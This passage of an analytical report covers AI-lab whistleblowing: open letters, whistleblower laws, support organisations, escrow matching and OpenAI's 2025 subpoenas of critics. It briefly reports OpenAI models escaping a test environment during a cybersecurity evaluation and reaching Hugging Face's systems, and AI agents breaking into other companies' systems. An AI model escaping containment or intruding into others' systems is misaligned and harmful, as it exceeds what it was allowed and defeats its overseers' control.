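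VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had announced the new committee a week before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. OpenAI had also changed its exit agreements before the signers published anything. Kokotajlo's refusal and the reporters who covered it deserve the credit for that reform. The letter did give lawmakers and campaigners a short account of why existing laws did not fit AI companies. Sayidali and colleagues still relied on it two years later when they argued for a federal whistleblower law.

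### Explaining the gap in numbers

Differences in personal risk explain a large part of the gap. An engineer who signed by name in June might fear for her job, her unvested shares and her chances at other labs. Even a 5% risk of losing $1 million would mean an expected loss of $50,000. She also had an incentive to free-ride by letting others sign. In November, signing offered immediate personal rewards and had managers' approval, and the employees with something to fear were those who didn't sign.

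The signatures of OpenAI's 11 participants in June support this explanation. Five former employees gave their names, while two former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. If still working at OpenAI had no bearing on who signed by name, all five names would belong to former employees only about once in 22 times. Eleven people are a small sample, but because they all backed the same demands on the same day, differences in agreement or urgency cannot easily explain the pattern.

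The possible consequences of signing cannot fully explain why so few current OpenAI employees signed, because they could sign anonymously and only four did. Anonymous signers still had to trust the organisers with their names, and their managers could try to identify them from a fairly short list of known critics. But many of their colleagues may have disagreed with the letter. Some presumably thought the risks it described were exaggerated, or that staff should argue about them inside the company.

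It is also difficult to infer agreement from the November signatures. Murati and Sutskever had built the case against Altman, yet both signed. Their signatures show that they wanted to end the crisis in the way that seemed available, not that they had full confidence in him. Some other employees certainly admired Altman, and others may have objected mainly to the board's refusal to explain itself. Nobody surveyed the staff privately, so there is no way to separate these groups.

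Urgency helps to explain how quickly employees signed in November. They had reason to think the company might collapse within days, and the share sale was only weeks away. In June the signers set no deadline, so an employee who agreed with them could wait to see what happened. But a deadline only hurries people who are already willing to act, and setting one in June would not have reduced what a current employee stood to lose by giving her name.

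The number of people asked to sign may matter as much as the risks of signing. Practically everyone at OpenAI heard about the November letter, so 97% is close to a true participation rate. The June organisers have not said how many people they approached, and they had good reason to approach few, since one hostile recipient could have exposed everyone. Their 13 signatures would be 43% of 30 people asked, but only 1.3% of 1,000. Without that figure, the gap between 747 and 13 signatures is weak evidence about people's willingness to sign.

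OpenAI's staff had many of the same colleagues and private channels in November 2023 and June 2024. Risky behaviour spreads most easily when people see several trusted contacts take part, and in November, staff who shared teams and managers could see this happen within hours as their colleagues signed. They used those ties to restore OpenAI's chief executive and keep the company's work going. The ties did not favour caution, and senior managers were better placed to use them than a former governance researcher was.

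People who worried about AI safety also signed the letter. Campbell told the jury she had signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever testified that he had signed to try to prevent the company's destruction, and that he had not been worried about losing his own shares. Both testified more than a year later, in a lawsuit about whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so they may have remembered their motives as better than they were. But they reasoned much as the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had, that it was better for their own company to develop AI than to leave it to another.

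## Legal protection and support organisations for whistleblowers

The June 2024 letter asked companies for promises because American law gave its signers little protection. Since then, California has passed a law to protect AI whistleblowers, the European Union has opened a reporting channel for them, and senators from both parties have proposed a federal law. Non-profits have also begun to offer free legal help, grants, and a way for colleagues who share a concern to find one another before speaking out.

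### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. An engineer who tells an official that her company cut short the safety tests on a new model may therefore have no protection if no law requires those tests.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. Federal laws for private companies mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's goes further. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

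Existing laws cover more than many insiders think, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies. California's labour code protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to the government or within the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may take an interest if a company hides major risks from investors or makes staff sign agreements that stop them from reporting to the SEC. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law, can help AI employees when a listed or SEC-registered company breaks securities law. An engineer may therefore have a stronger case if her company lied to investors about its tests than if it only ran bad ones.

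Federal trade secret law has the same gap. Since 2016 it has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

### California, the European Union and the federal bill

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. The European Union relies on its 2019 whistleblower directive, which now also covers breaches of the AI Act. The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill.

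| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person can report | Danger of a catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or weak security that could let others steal AI technology |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of the breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
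| Who can receive the report | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or public authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Congress, the Justice Department and other authorities, or the employer |
| Remedies | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Penalties and compensation under each country's law | Reinstatement and double back pay |

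California's SB 53 counts a danger as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's "substantial and specific" standard, which courts have applied for decades without requiring a catastrophe. An employee who expects a model to help criminals break into a single hospital might meet the federal standard but not California's.

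SB 53 also leaves out most of a lab's staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger the safety team missed does not qualify if managing such risks is not her job.

An employee may also be protected through California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. A company that breaks its own plan breaks the law, and the state's general labour code protects any employee who reports that. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on their response to anyone who reports a concern.

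The EU's AI Act has narrowed the gap in whistleblower protection by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. An employee who reports that her company has not done so is therefore reporting a breach of the Act. In November 2025 the European AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. In August 2026, EU law began to protect people who report breaches of the Act from retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool, but a European court may be unable to help her if her American employer dismisses her.

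Even a whistleblower with strong legal protection may have to contest her employer's explanation for firing her. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Under both SB 53 and the EU directive, once an employee has made a basic case that her report led to her dismissal, the employer has to prove that it had another reason.

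Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists journalists among the people who can receive a protected report. The EU directive protects public disclosures only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

### The federal bill in Congress

Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate sent it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. The Office of Senator Coons (2025) announced a matching House bill from a Republican and a Democrat, and listed Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, among the supporters. According to the Office of Senator Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 whistleblower and AI groups wrote to the committee's chairman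 to support it.

To be protected under the bill, an employee would need only a reasonable belief in the danger she reported. Her company could not use a contract signed in advance to force the dispute into private arbitration. If it retaliated, she could win back her job and receive twice the pay she had lost, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a guide to the bill. She would have six years to file a claim, but the bill offers no financial reward for reporting, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes.

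In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September Grassley tried and failed to get the original bill through by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. One objection is therefore enough to stop a bill from passing this way, even if a coalition of 22 groups has helped it find sponsors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's may have been one of them.

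The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Free lawyers and defence funds

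AIWI mainly helps insiders decide whom to ask for help. Its Contact Hub is a directory of support organisations, and its Third Opinion service connects anonymous insiders with experts who can assess a concern without seeing confidential information. AIWI asks people who want help choosing an organisation not to describe what they have seen. Their conversations with AIWI have no legal privilege, so a court could order AIWI to reveal them.

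Lawyers can offer that privilege. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* describes three organisations that give free legal advice, will speak to people anonymously at first, and make grants:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) concentrates on AI safety. It pays for outside lawyers and court costs in American cases, and also helps people who support a whistleblower, such as relatives and journalists.
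- Psst supports people in technology companies and government. Its grants can cover security, mental health care, living expenses during a case and help with changing careers, though it pays for outside lawyers only to a limited extent.
- The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers since 2017, in health care and other industries as well as technology. It covers the same personal costs as Psst and pays for outside lawyers, but does not usually support people for the long term.

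The Signals Network handled about 40 cases in a recent year, a third of them in technology, according to AIWI. None of the three charges the people it helps. AIWI does not name the funds' donors, saying only that they are "all passionate about the risks from AI". Several of the best-known donors to AI safety have also invested in Anthropic, so someone with a complaint about a lab could reasonably ask whether the people paying her lawyer own shares in it or in a rival.

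AIWI reports that legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, and that whistleblowers on average earn 7% to 10% less each year afterwards. In a hypothetical case, an engineer has a 20% chance of suffering retaliation that would cost her $1 million in shares and $100,000 in legal fees, so her expected loss is $220,000. A free lawyer would reduce it to $200,000, which is unlikely to change her mind about reporting. A data-labelling contractor with the same risk and legal fees but no shares would have an expected loss of $20,000, and a free lawyer would remove all of it.

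Early legal advice can help the engineer more than a grant. If a lawyer works for free and shows her how to report with half the risk of retaliation, her expected loss falls to $100,000. AIWI therefore urges people to speak to a lawyer before raising a concern, even inside the company.

### A disclosure through Psst's Safe

Psst also tries to address a problem that money cannot solve, which is that many people with evidence wait for a colleague to come forward first. Mark MacGann, who leaked more than 100,000 Uber records, has said he waited many months for that reason, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*.

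Psst's Safe is an encrypted online deposit box where an engineer can leave what she knows, even if it is only a fragment. Psst warns people never to use a work phone or computer for this. She can then ask to speak to a lawyer or a journalist, or leave the information in the Safe and stay anonymous. If she leaves it there, Psst looks for deposits from other people at the same organisation with similar concerns. When it finds one, it can help them decide what to do together, and acts only as they wish.

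An information escrow is a service that holds a disclosure in confidence until a set condition is met. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012). One of their examples is a victim of sexual harassment who deposits a complaint with instructions to send it to the authorities only if someone else complains about the same person.

Suppose two engineers have each seen a dangerous test result, and each would report it only if one other person did. In Granovetter's terms, both have a threshold of 1. On their own, they wait for each other indefinitely. An escrow lets each of them deposit a report to be released only if a second one arrives. The holder then releases both together, so neither engineer has to go first. If no second report arrives, the employer never learns of the first.

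Jennifer Gibson, who co-founded Psst, told GIJN that she loosely modelled the Safe on Callisto, a service that helps American students report sexual assault. Callisto matches students who name the same attacker. AI incidents are harder to match, because one employee may describe a shortened test and another a strange result without either knowing they have seen parts of the same problem.

In its first year Psst received about 100 requests for support, 55 of them through a trial version of the Safe. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer straight away. Gibson said the matching system had found at least one person whose concerns were similar to an anonymous colleague's, but that few people knew about the feature. So far Psst has shown that insiders want confidential legal advice, but it has much less evidence that matching leads more of them to speak.

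### The limits of matching

An escrow is of little use unless enough people deposit. If N people know about a problem and each independently deposits a report with probability q, the chance that any one depositor finds a match is

1 − (1 − q)^(N − 1).

The table gives this chance for some invented values, assuming that the holder recognises every match.

| People who know of the problem | Each deposits with 2% probability | Each deposits with 10% probability |
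|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 34% |
| 20 | 32% | 86% |

The most closely guarded dangers are therefore the hardest to match, and also the hardest to report anonymously. If only five people knew about something and two of them report it, the employer can start by assuming a 40% chance that any one of the five was a source. If 20 people knew, the chance is 10%.

Employers have new ways to narrow down who leaked information. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and work out which employees could have seen the information. A date or an unusual phrase in a disclosure might be enough to identify its source. A lawyer can remove such details, but this makes the disclosure harder for a regulator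 to check.

Depositors also have to trust the holder, who could be hacked, make a mistake or face a court order. Legal privilege helps against a court order but doesn't prevent hacking. GIJN reports that Harvard researchers are developing a different tool, MyPrivacyPolls Gray, which sends a disclosure straight to a journalist and keeps no copy on any server. This prevents theft from a server, but it also means the tool can't hold a disclosure until a second report arrives.

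A match can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Two engineers may have heard the same rumour, much as Sutskever's memo relied heavily on what Murati had told him. The holder would need to ask each person what they saw for themselves. Waiting for a match is also dangerous if the company is about to release the model, because an engineer who would have gone to a regulator alone might leave her report in the Safe until it is too late.

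### Six named cases and sixteen anonymous ones

AIWI has collected case studies of six named whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous disclosures at AI and other technology companies. It chose these 22 after reviewing more than 70 cases, and relied on public sources such as news reports, congressional records and the whistleblowers' own accounts. It invited the named individuals to comment but did not ask the companies to confirm anything.

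| Whistleblower and company | What changed at the company | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Dropped its exit terms | Runs a forecasting organisation |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Paused work on Instagram for children | Founded a non-profit |
| Jack Poulson, Google | Ended a censored search engine for China | Resigned |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Recalled two million vehicles | Won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed |
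| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Updated safety features in an image generator | Still works there |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Reorganised its work on AI ethics | Lost her job and founded an institute |

All six whistleblowers tried internal channels before going outside their companies. AIWI found some change at the company in every case and legal support in three, though others may have had a lawyer without saying so. Krupski won his legal case but benefited little from it.

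The perfect record of change is weak evidence of what the next whistleblower can expect because, as with open letters, failed attempts are less likely to become public. AIWI could have reported six successes out of six even if none of the cases it left out had changed anything. It is also uncertain whether the whistleblowers caused the changes. AIWI says in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced several pieces of legislation, including SB 53, and in another that the direct link to policy is unknown, which is easier to defend.

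The six are also a poor guide to the frontier labs. Haugen disclosed harm from social media, Krupski reported on cars, and Poulson objected to censorship. Only Kokotajlo acted out of concern about where advanced AI as a whole was heading.

The sixteen anonymous cases date from March 2025 to February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In April 2025, for instance, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. At xAI, more than 30 current and former data labellers reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children when users asked for them. After journalists published a Meta document that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies.

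AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure. That may be right, but a hand-picked collection of cases cannot establish it. All sixteen anonymous insiders went to journalists, which is unsurprising because AIWI looked only at public sources and would have missed any report to a regulator that stayed confidential. The cases do show that some insiders choose the press even though the new American rules offer little protection for doing so.

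### What insiders know about their options

AIWI says that insiders have options besides a journalist or a private lawyer, that they may be protected even if no law specifically mentions their AI risk, and that contacting a support organisation doesn't commit them to disclosing anything. It often hears from insiders who believe otherwise on one of these points. In its interviews, some current and former lab staff said they did not understand or trust their company's internal procedures, and one felt uncomfortable even asking about them.

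These accounts show that such misunderstandings exist, but not how common they are, because people who contact AIWI are more worried than most of their colleagues and probably better informed about outside help. Researchers could ask a random sample of lab staff whether they know where to report a danger, whether they think the report would stay confidential, and what they expect would happen to them. Without such a survey, nobody can say how much of the silence inside labs comes from ignorance, how much from fear, and how much from confidence that management is handling the risks.

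### Confidentiality and internal channels

Employers have good reasons to want some information kept secret. A rival could profit from details of how a lab trains its models, and a hostile government could use a description of the lab's security to steal the models. Criminals might learn from a public warning which model can help them design a weapon. Grassley's bill treats the theft of AI technology as a danger worth reporting, and the signers of the June 2024 open letter agreed that staff should protect trade secrets.

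Managers can also argue that they should hear concerns first because they can check and fix them fastest. An engineer may have seen one alarming test without knowing that another team has already dealt with the problem. If she goes to a newspaper, she may frighten the public needlessly and damage an innocent colleague's reputation. Many whistleblowers do try to raise concerns internally first, including about three quarters of those who received SEC awards.

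Internal channels can also benefit the company. According to AIWI, a 2007 PricewaterhouseCoopers study found that whistleblowers detected 43% of fraud at private corporations, while professional auditors detected 19%. The finding may not apply to AI safety, since fraud is usually easier to recognise than a danger that has not yet caused harm.

The argument for reporting internally first depends on whether the internal channel works, which outsiders have had little chance to check. When AIWI launched a campaign on the subject in July 2025, five of the six AI companies it looked at had not published their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had published its policy, but only after the dispute over its exit agreements.

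AIWI and a coalition of whistleblowing and AI groups asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies as a minimum. These policies set out who investigates a complaint and what protection the employee has, so publishing them should reveal no trade secrets. The coalition also wanted regular reports on how the whistleblowing systems performed. Those reports would be more useful than the policies, because a company can retaliate even after promising not to. If labs published how many concerns staff raised, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who raised them still worked there a year later, an engineer could judge the risk before reporting a concern.

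## Advocacy coalitions, street protest and the subpoenas of 2025

In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are orders to hand over documents or give evidence in a court case, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. One was Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which pays for whistleblowers' lawyers. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk was behind the non-profits. Several of them said the company was trying to intimidate them and find out whom they talked to.

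### A few groups, several campaigns

In 2025 OpenAI was planning to restructure so that investors would have more say and its founding non-profit less. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to allow the change, and a handful of groups campaigned to influence them.

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, published a 50-page report, *The OpenAI Files*, with the Tech Oversight Project, another watchdog. It also organised an open letter, signed by more than 10,000 people, asking OpenAI to explain the restructuring. Encode, a policy group, worked on that letter and joined LASST on another, Not For Private Gain. Ekō, a campaigning organisation, ran its own campaign. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, worked with several of the groups on Not For Private Gain. He listed these overlaps in a thread, which the blogger thezvi reproduces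 in *OpenAI #15*.

The same few people were behind several of the four campaigns against the restructuring that appeared in the news. The organisations involved were also very small. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee, and it took in less than $75,000 in a year, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 when she was 15, had three full-time staff. It had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law, and later helped lab staff with an open letter in July 2026.

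These groups depended on ties to insiders. Johnston based parts of *The OpenAI Files* on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, so his emails were valuable to OpenAI even though his budget was small.

### What OpenAI demanded

On 19 August 2025 a process server knocked on Johnston's door in Oklahoma. Johnston was in California and received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for himself and one for The Midas Project. The same month a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode also received one.

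OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the list of documents that OpenAI had demanded from Encode. Six of the nine requests concerned Musk, his associates, Meta or a bid to buy OpenAI. OpenAI asked, for instance, whether Musk had helped to found Encode or given it money. The other three went much further:

- the name of every funder of Encode, with the amount and date of each gift
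- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI

Legislators were still debating SB 53 when Calvin received his subpoena. If he had complied, OpenAI could have read his messages to legislators about a bill that would regulate the company. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, and Calvin said the subpoena covered his private messages with former OpenAI staff.

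OpenAI asked The Midas Project for similar material about its funders and the restructuring, but not about SB 53. It reportedly asked LASST for everything on two other California bills, one an earlier safety bill and the other a bill that might have blocked the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity also received subpoenas.

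### OpenAI's reasons and the groups' replies

Musk was suing OpenAI to stop the restructuring, and OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing him of harassment. Encode, which was not a party to the case, had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon found it odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI wanted to know "whether Encode is working in collaboration with third parties" that competed with OpenAI.

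Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said lawyers usually begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He also said that the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had only suggested ways to align it with other rules.

That last claim is hard to accept as it stands, because OpenAI had asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had joined an international framework such as the EU's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements.

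Encode replied that Musk did not fund it and had never spoken to it, and it refused to hand over any documents. Johnston said he would have answered a simple question about Musk with "man I wish". The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting, months before its subpoena arrived, that it had no relationship with Musk.

Kwon also described The Midas Project as one of several groups that had "suddenly" appeared and backed Musk's position. Johnston answered that he had formed it 19 months earlier and had publicly criticised Musk's own AI company, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. Nineteen months before October 2025 was March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. But the timing is weak evidence that the group had a secret donor, especially given its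 small income.

OpenAI had better reason to ask about FLI, because Musk and his foundation had been major donors. But past gifts do not show that he directed FLI's work in 2025.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, said most of the AI safety community was sceptical of OpenAI's for-profit plans. That scepticism also explains the groups' shared opposition to the restructuring more simply than a common funder would.

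Page objected that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that none of the other subpoenaed groups he knew of had filed a brief in the case. The groups had all campaigned against the restructuring. Page was a critic of the restructuring himself, but readers can check both points in public documents. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, also found it hard to see how the requests were relevant to the lawsuit. He thought such tactics might suit a fight between two giant companies but were oppressive when used on non-profits.

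The requests alone do not prove that OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that the leaders might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon's defence makes that explanation less likely, because he said the lawyers had done nothing unusual when he could have blamed them.

### What the courts decided

In late August 2025 a magistrate judge stopped OpenAI from seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company or Meta's possible part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The judge had earlier allowed some of this but reconsidered after "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI wanted, according to Field. The order weakened OpenAI's grounds for some of its questions but did not settle whether a company may demand a non-profit's lobbying emails.

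The subpoenas ended without much of a legal fight. Encode sent its objections, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers were polite to each other, and that by October the period for collecting evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not consider his underlying claims, Metz and Rocha report in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*.

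### The cost to small organisations

Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin estimated saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of The Midas Project's yearly income but would have been negligible for OpenAI, which investors were valuing at about $500 billion.

Johnston then tried to buy insurance against future legal costs, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one of them because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The subpoena therefore did him lasting harm, even though he could refuse to hand over documents.

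More than 10,000 people signed the letter about the restructuring, and its organiser received two subpoenas. As in the earlier model of safety in numbers, a long list of names did little to protect the organiser. Here the signers were also partly exposed, because OpenAI's demand covered private information about them held by The Midas Project.

Former employees who had spoken to advocates about OpenAI in confidence also had reason to worry, because the company might obtain their messages through a lawsuit that involved neither them nor the advocates. Advocates can promise discretion but usually cannot offer the legal privilege that lawyers can. Nobody has counted how many insiders stopped talking to these groups as a result, and those who did would probably not say so publicly.

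The subpoenas brought OpenAI's critics more public support. Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 before describing his experience, because he did not want the dispute to distract from the bill. His account spread widely, and former OpenAI staff and DeepMind's Neel Nanda criticised the company. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised it, writing that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He praised Daniel Kokotajlo for standing up to OpenAI over its exit agreements, and said the company should have learned from that never to appear to target "the little guy".

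Achiam's post is a small example of outside advocates making it easier for an insider to speak. Because Calvin had already published the facts, Achiam could say he disapproved without leaking anything, though he still took a risk by criticising his employer under his own name. Encode's experience of such pressure may not be typical, because a group that quietly dropped a campaign after receiving a subpoena would attract no attention.

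SB 53, which the campaigners supported, became law, but in October 2025 OpenAI completed the restructuring they had opposed. Neither result shows what would have happened without the subpoenas.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 a much broader alliance published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its 34 principles fall under five themes: keeping humans in charge, preventing concentration of power, protecting human experience, preserving human agency and liberty, and holding companies accountable. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate it, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

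More than 40 organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). They included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Individual supporters included the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The AI safety groups FLI, LASST, PauseAI (which organises protests) and ControlAI (which lobbies legislators for limits on the most powerful systems) also endorsed it.

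These groups have different reasons to worry about AI. An actors' union fears that studios will replace its members with digital copies, parents' groups worry about what chatbots tell children, and PauseAI fears human extinction. Tegmark offered them a common description of the problem, a "race to replace" in which a few companies try to build machines that can do every human job. Unions trying to save jobs and safety groups trying to save lives can both oppose that race.

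Their agreement is better evidence than agreement among the same number of AI safety groups would be, because teachers' unions and churches did not learn about AI from the same web forums. It still does not amount to 40 independent judgements, because FLI helped to coordinate the text and union leaders can endorse a declaration without asking their members.

Some of the coalition's demands are specific, such as forbidding governments from treating AI systems as legal persons and requiring labels on AI-generated content. Others leave hard questions open, such as the call for criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm. Members would probably disagree about what qualifies. A safety group might think of a laboratory accident, a parents' group of a teenager's suicide, and a union of mass layoffs. California's legislators had to settle such a question when they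 wrote SB 53, and they set figures for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. The coalition might lose many of its members if it tried to agree on figures.

A broad coalition is more useful for getting a politician's attention than for telling her what to write in a bill. It may also leave the safety groups with less than they hoped for, because a legislator could satisfy many of the signatories with labels and protections for children while doing nothing about the systems PauseAI fears most.

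### Who pays for the movement

OpenAI's suspicion of Musk was one version of a wider charge that a few rich donors are behind what looks like a popular movement. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, as saying that the company's critics "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" when asked who funds them. Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff simply cared about the subject.

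Both can be right, because people may sincerely hold a belief that a donor pays them to promote. In the larger coalitions, wealthy funders do have a formal role. The five co-founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations with a similar name to the declaration, include Frank McCourt, the billionaire founder of Project Liberty, and Anthony Aguirre of FLI. Project Liberty, FLI and the philanthropic Omidyar Network sit on the coalition's steering committee. The coalition also connects large donors to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a member group that advises insiders.

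Funders on a steering committee can influence which campaigns go ahead, which is a reason for the coalition's members to publish their donors. It does not mean that the donors created the concern about AI. Teachers' and actors' unions have their own members and dues, and would have reasons to worry about AI without FLI's money. The charge that donors created the concern is more plausible for small policy groups that could not exist without grants, which also most need donors willing to offend a rich company.

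The Pro-Human AI Coalition also plans to design AI systems that it considers safe and fair, and to encourage demand for alternatives to existing products. This plan reflects a milder form of the reasoning that led Altman and Amodei to found AI companies. The coalition's campaigners could end up promoting technology that some of its backers help to build, which is a good reason to ask about critics' commercial interests too.

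If money from a few donors discredits a political position, it discredits the industry's at least as much as FLI's. In early 2026 FLI launched an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. thezvi puts the super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz at over $100 million. A super PAC is a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. thezvi, a hostile critic of this one, says it exists to oppose any regulation of AI.

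### Street protest

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in 2023, the same year as FLI's pause letter. The group wants an international halt to training the most powerful models and uses only lawful protest. StopAI, a group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's office there, and police have arrested some of them.

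PauseAI's early protests were small. A handful of people demonstrated outside Microsoft's office in Brussels in May 2023, and a few dozen gathered outside Google DeepMind's office in London in June 2025.

The larger crowd in London might mean that PauseAI had more members by then, or it might have been a response to the news, because the protesters were accusing Google of releasing a new model without the safety information it had promised. Marches in San Francisco followed in 2026, a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems and labs paused some of their own training. Even a much larger turnout there would not show that membership was the cause, since such news can draw people who belong to no group.

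A crowd also protects people more at a legal march than at a blockade. Marchers risk little, and an employer is less likely to notice any one of them in a crowd of a thousand. A blockade is riskier because police can arrest everyone in the doorway, and a sixth person who sits down there doesn't make the first five any safer. StopAI therefore probably needs people who will join when very few others do, or close friends who would be embarrassed to let one another down, like some of the Freedom Summer volunteers. PauseAI can hope to attract acquaintances and strangers, but the Hong Kong experiment suggests that some of them will stay home if they think enough others are going.

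### The November 2026 elections

Far more people voted on AI than marched about it. In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), apparently citing the same poll, reports that 56% of voters called them a "crucial or major factor". Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

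The pollsters asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter angry about her electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared human extinction. A voter who wanted more data centres built might have given that answer too. The ballot measures show more clearly what voters wanted, but they concern buildings, power and water, which AI safety groups have rarely made their main subject.

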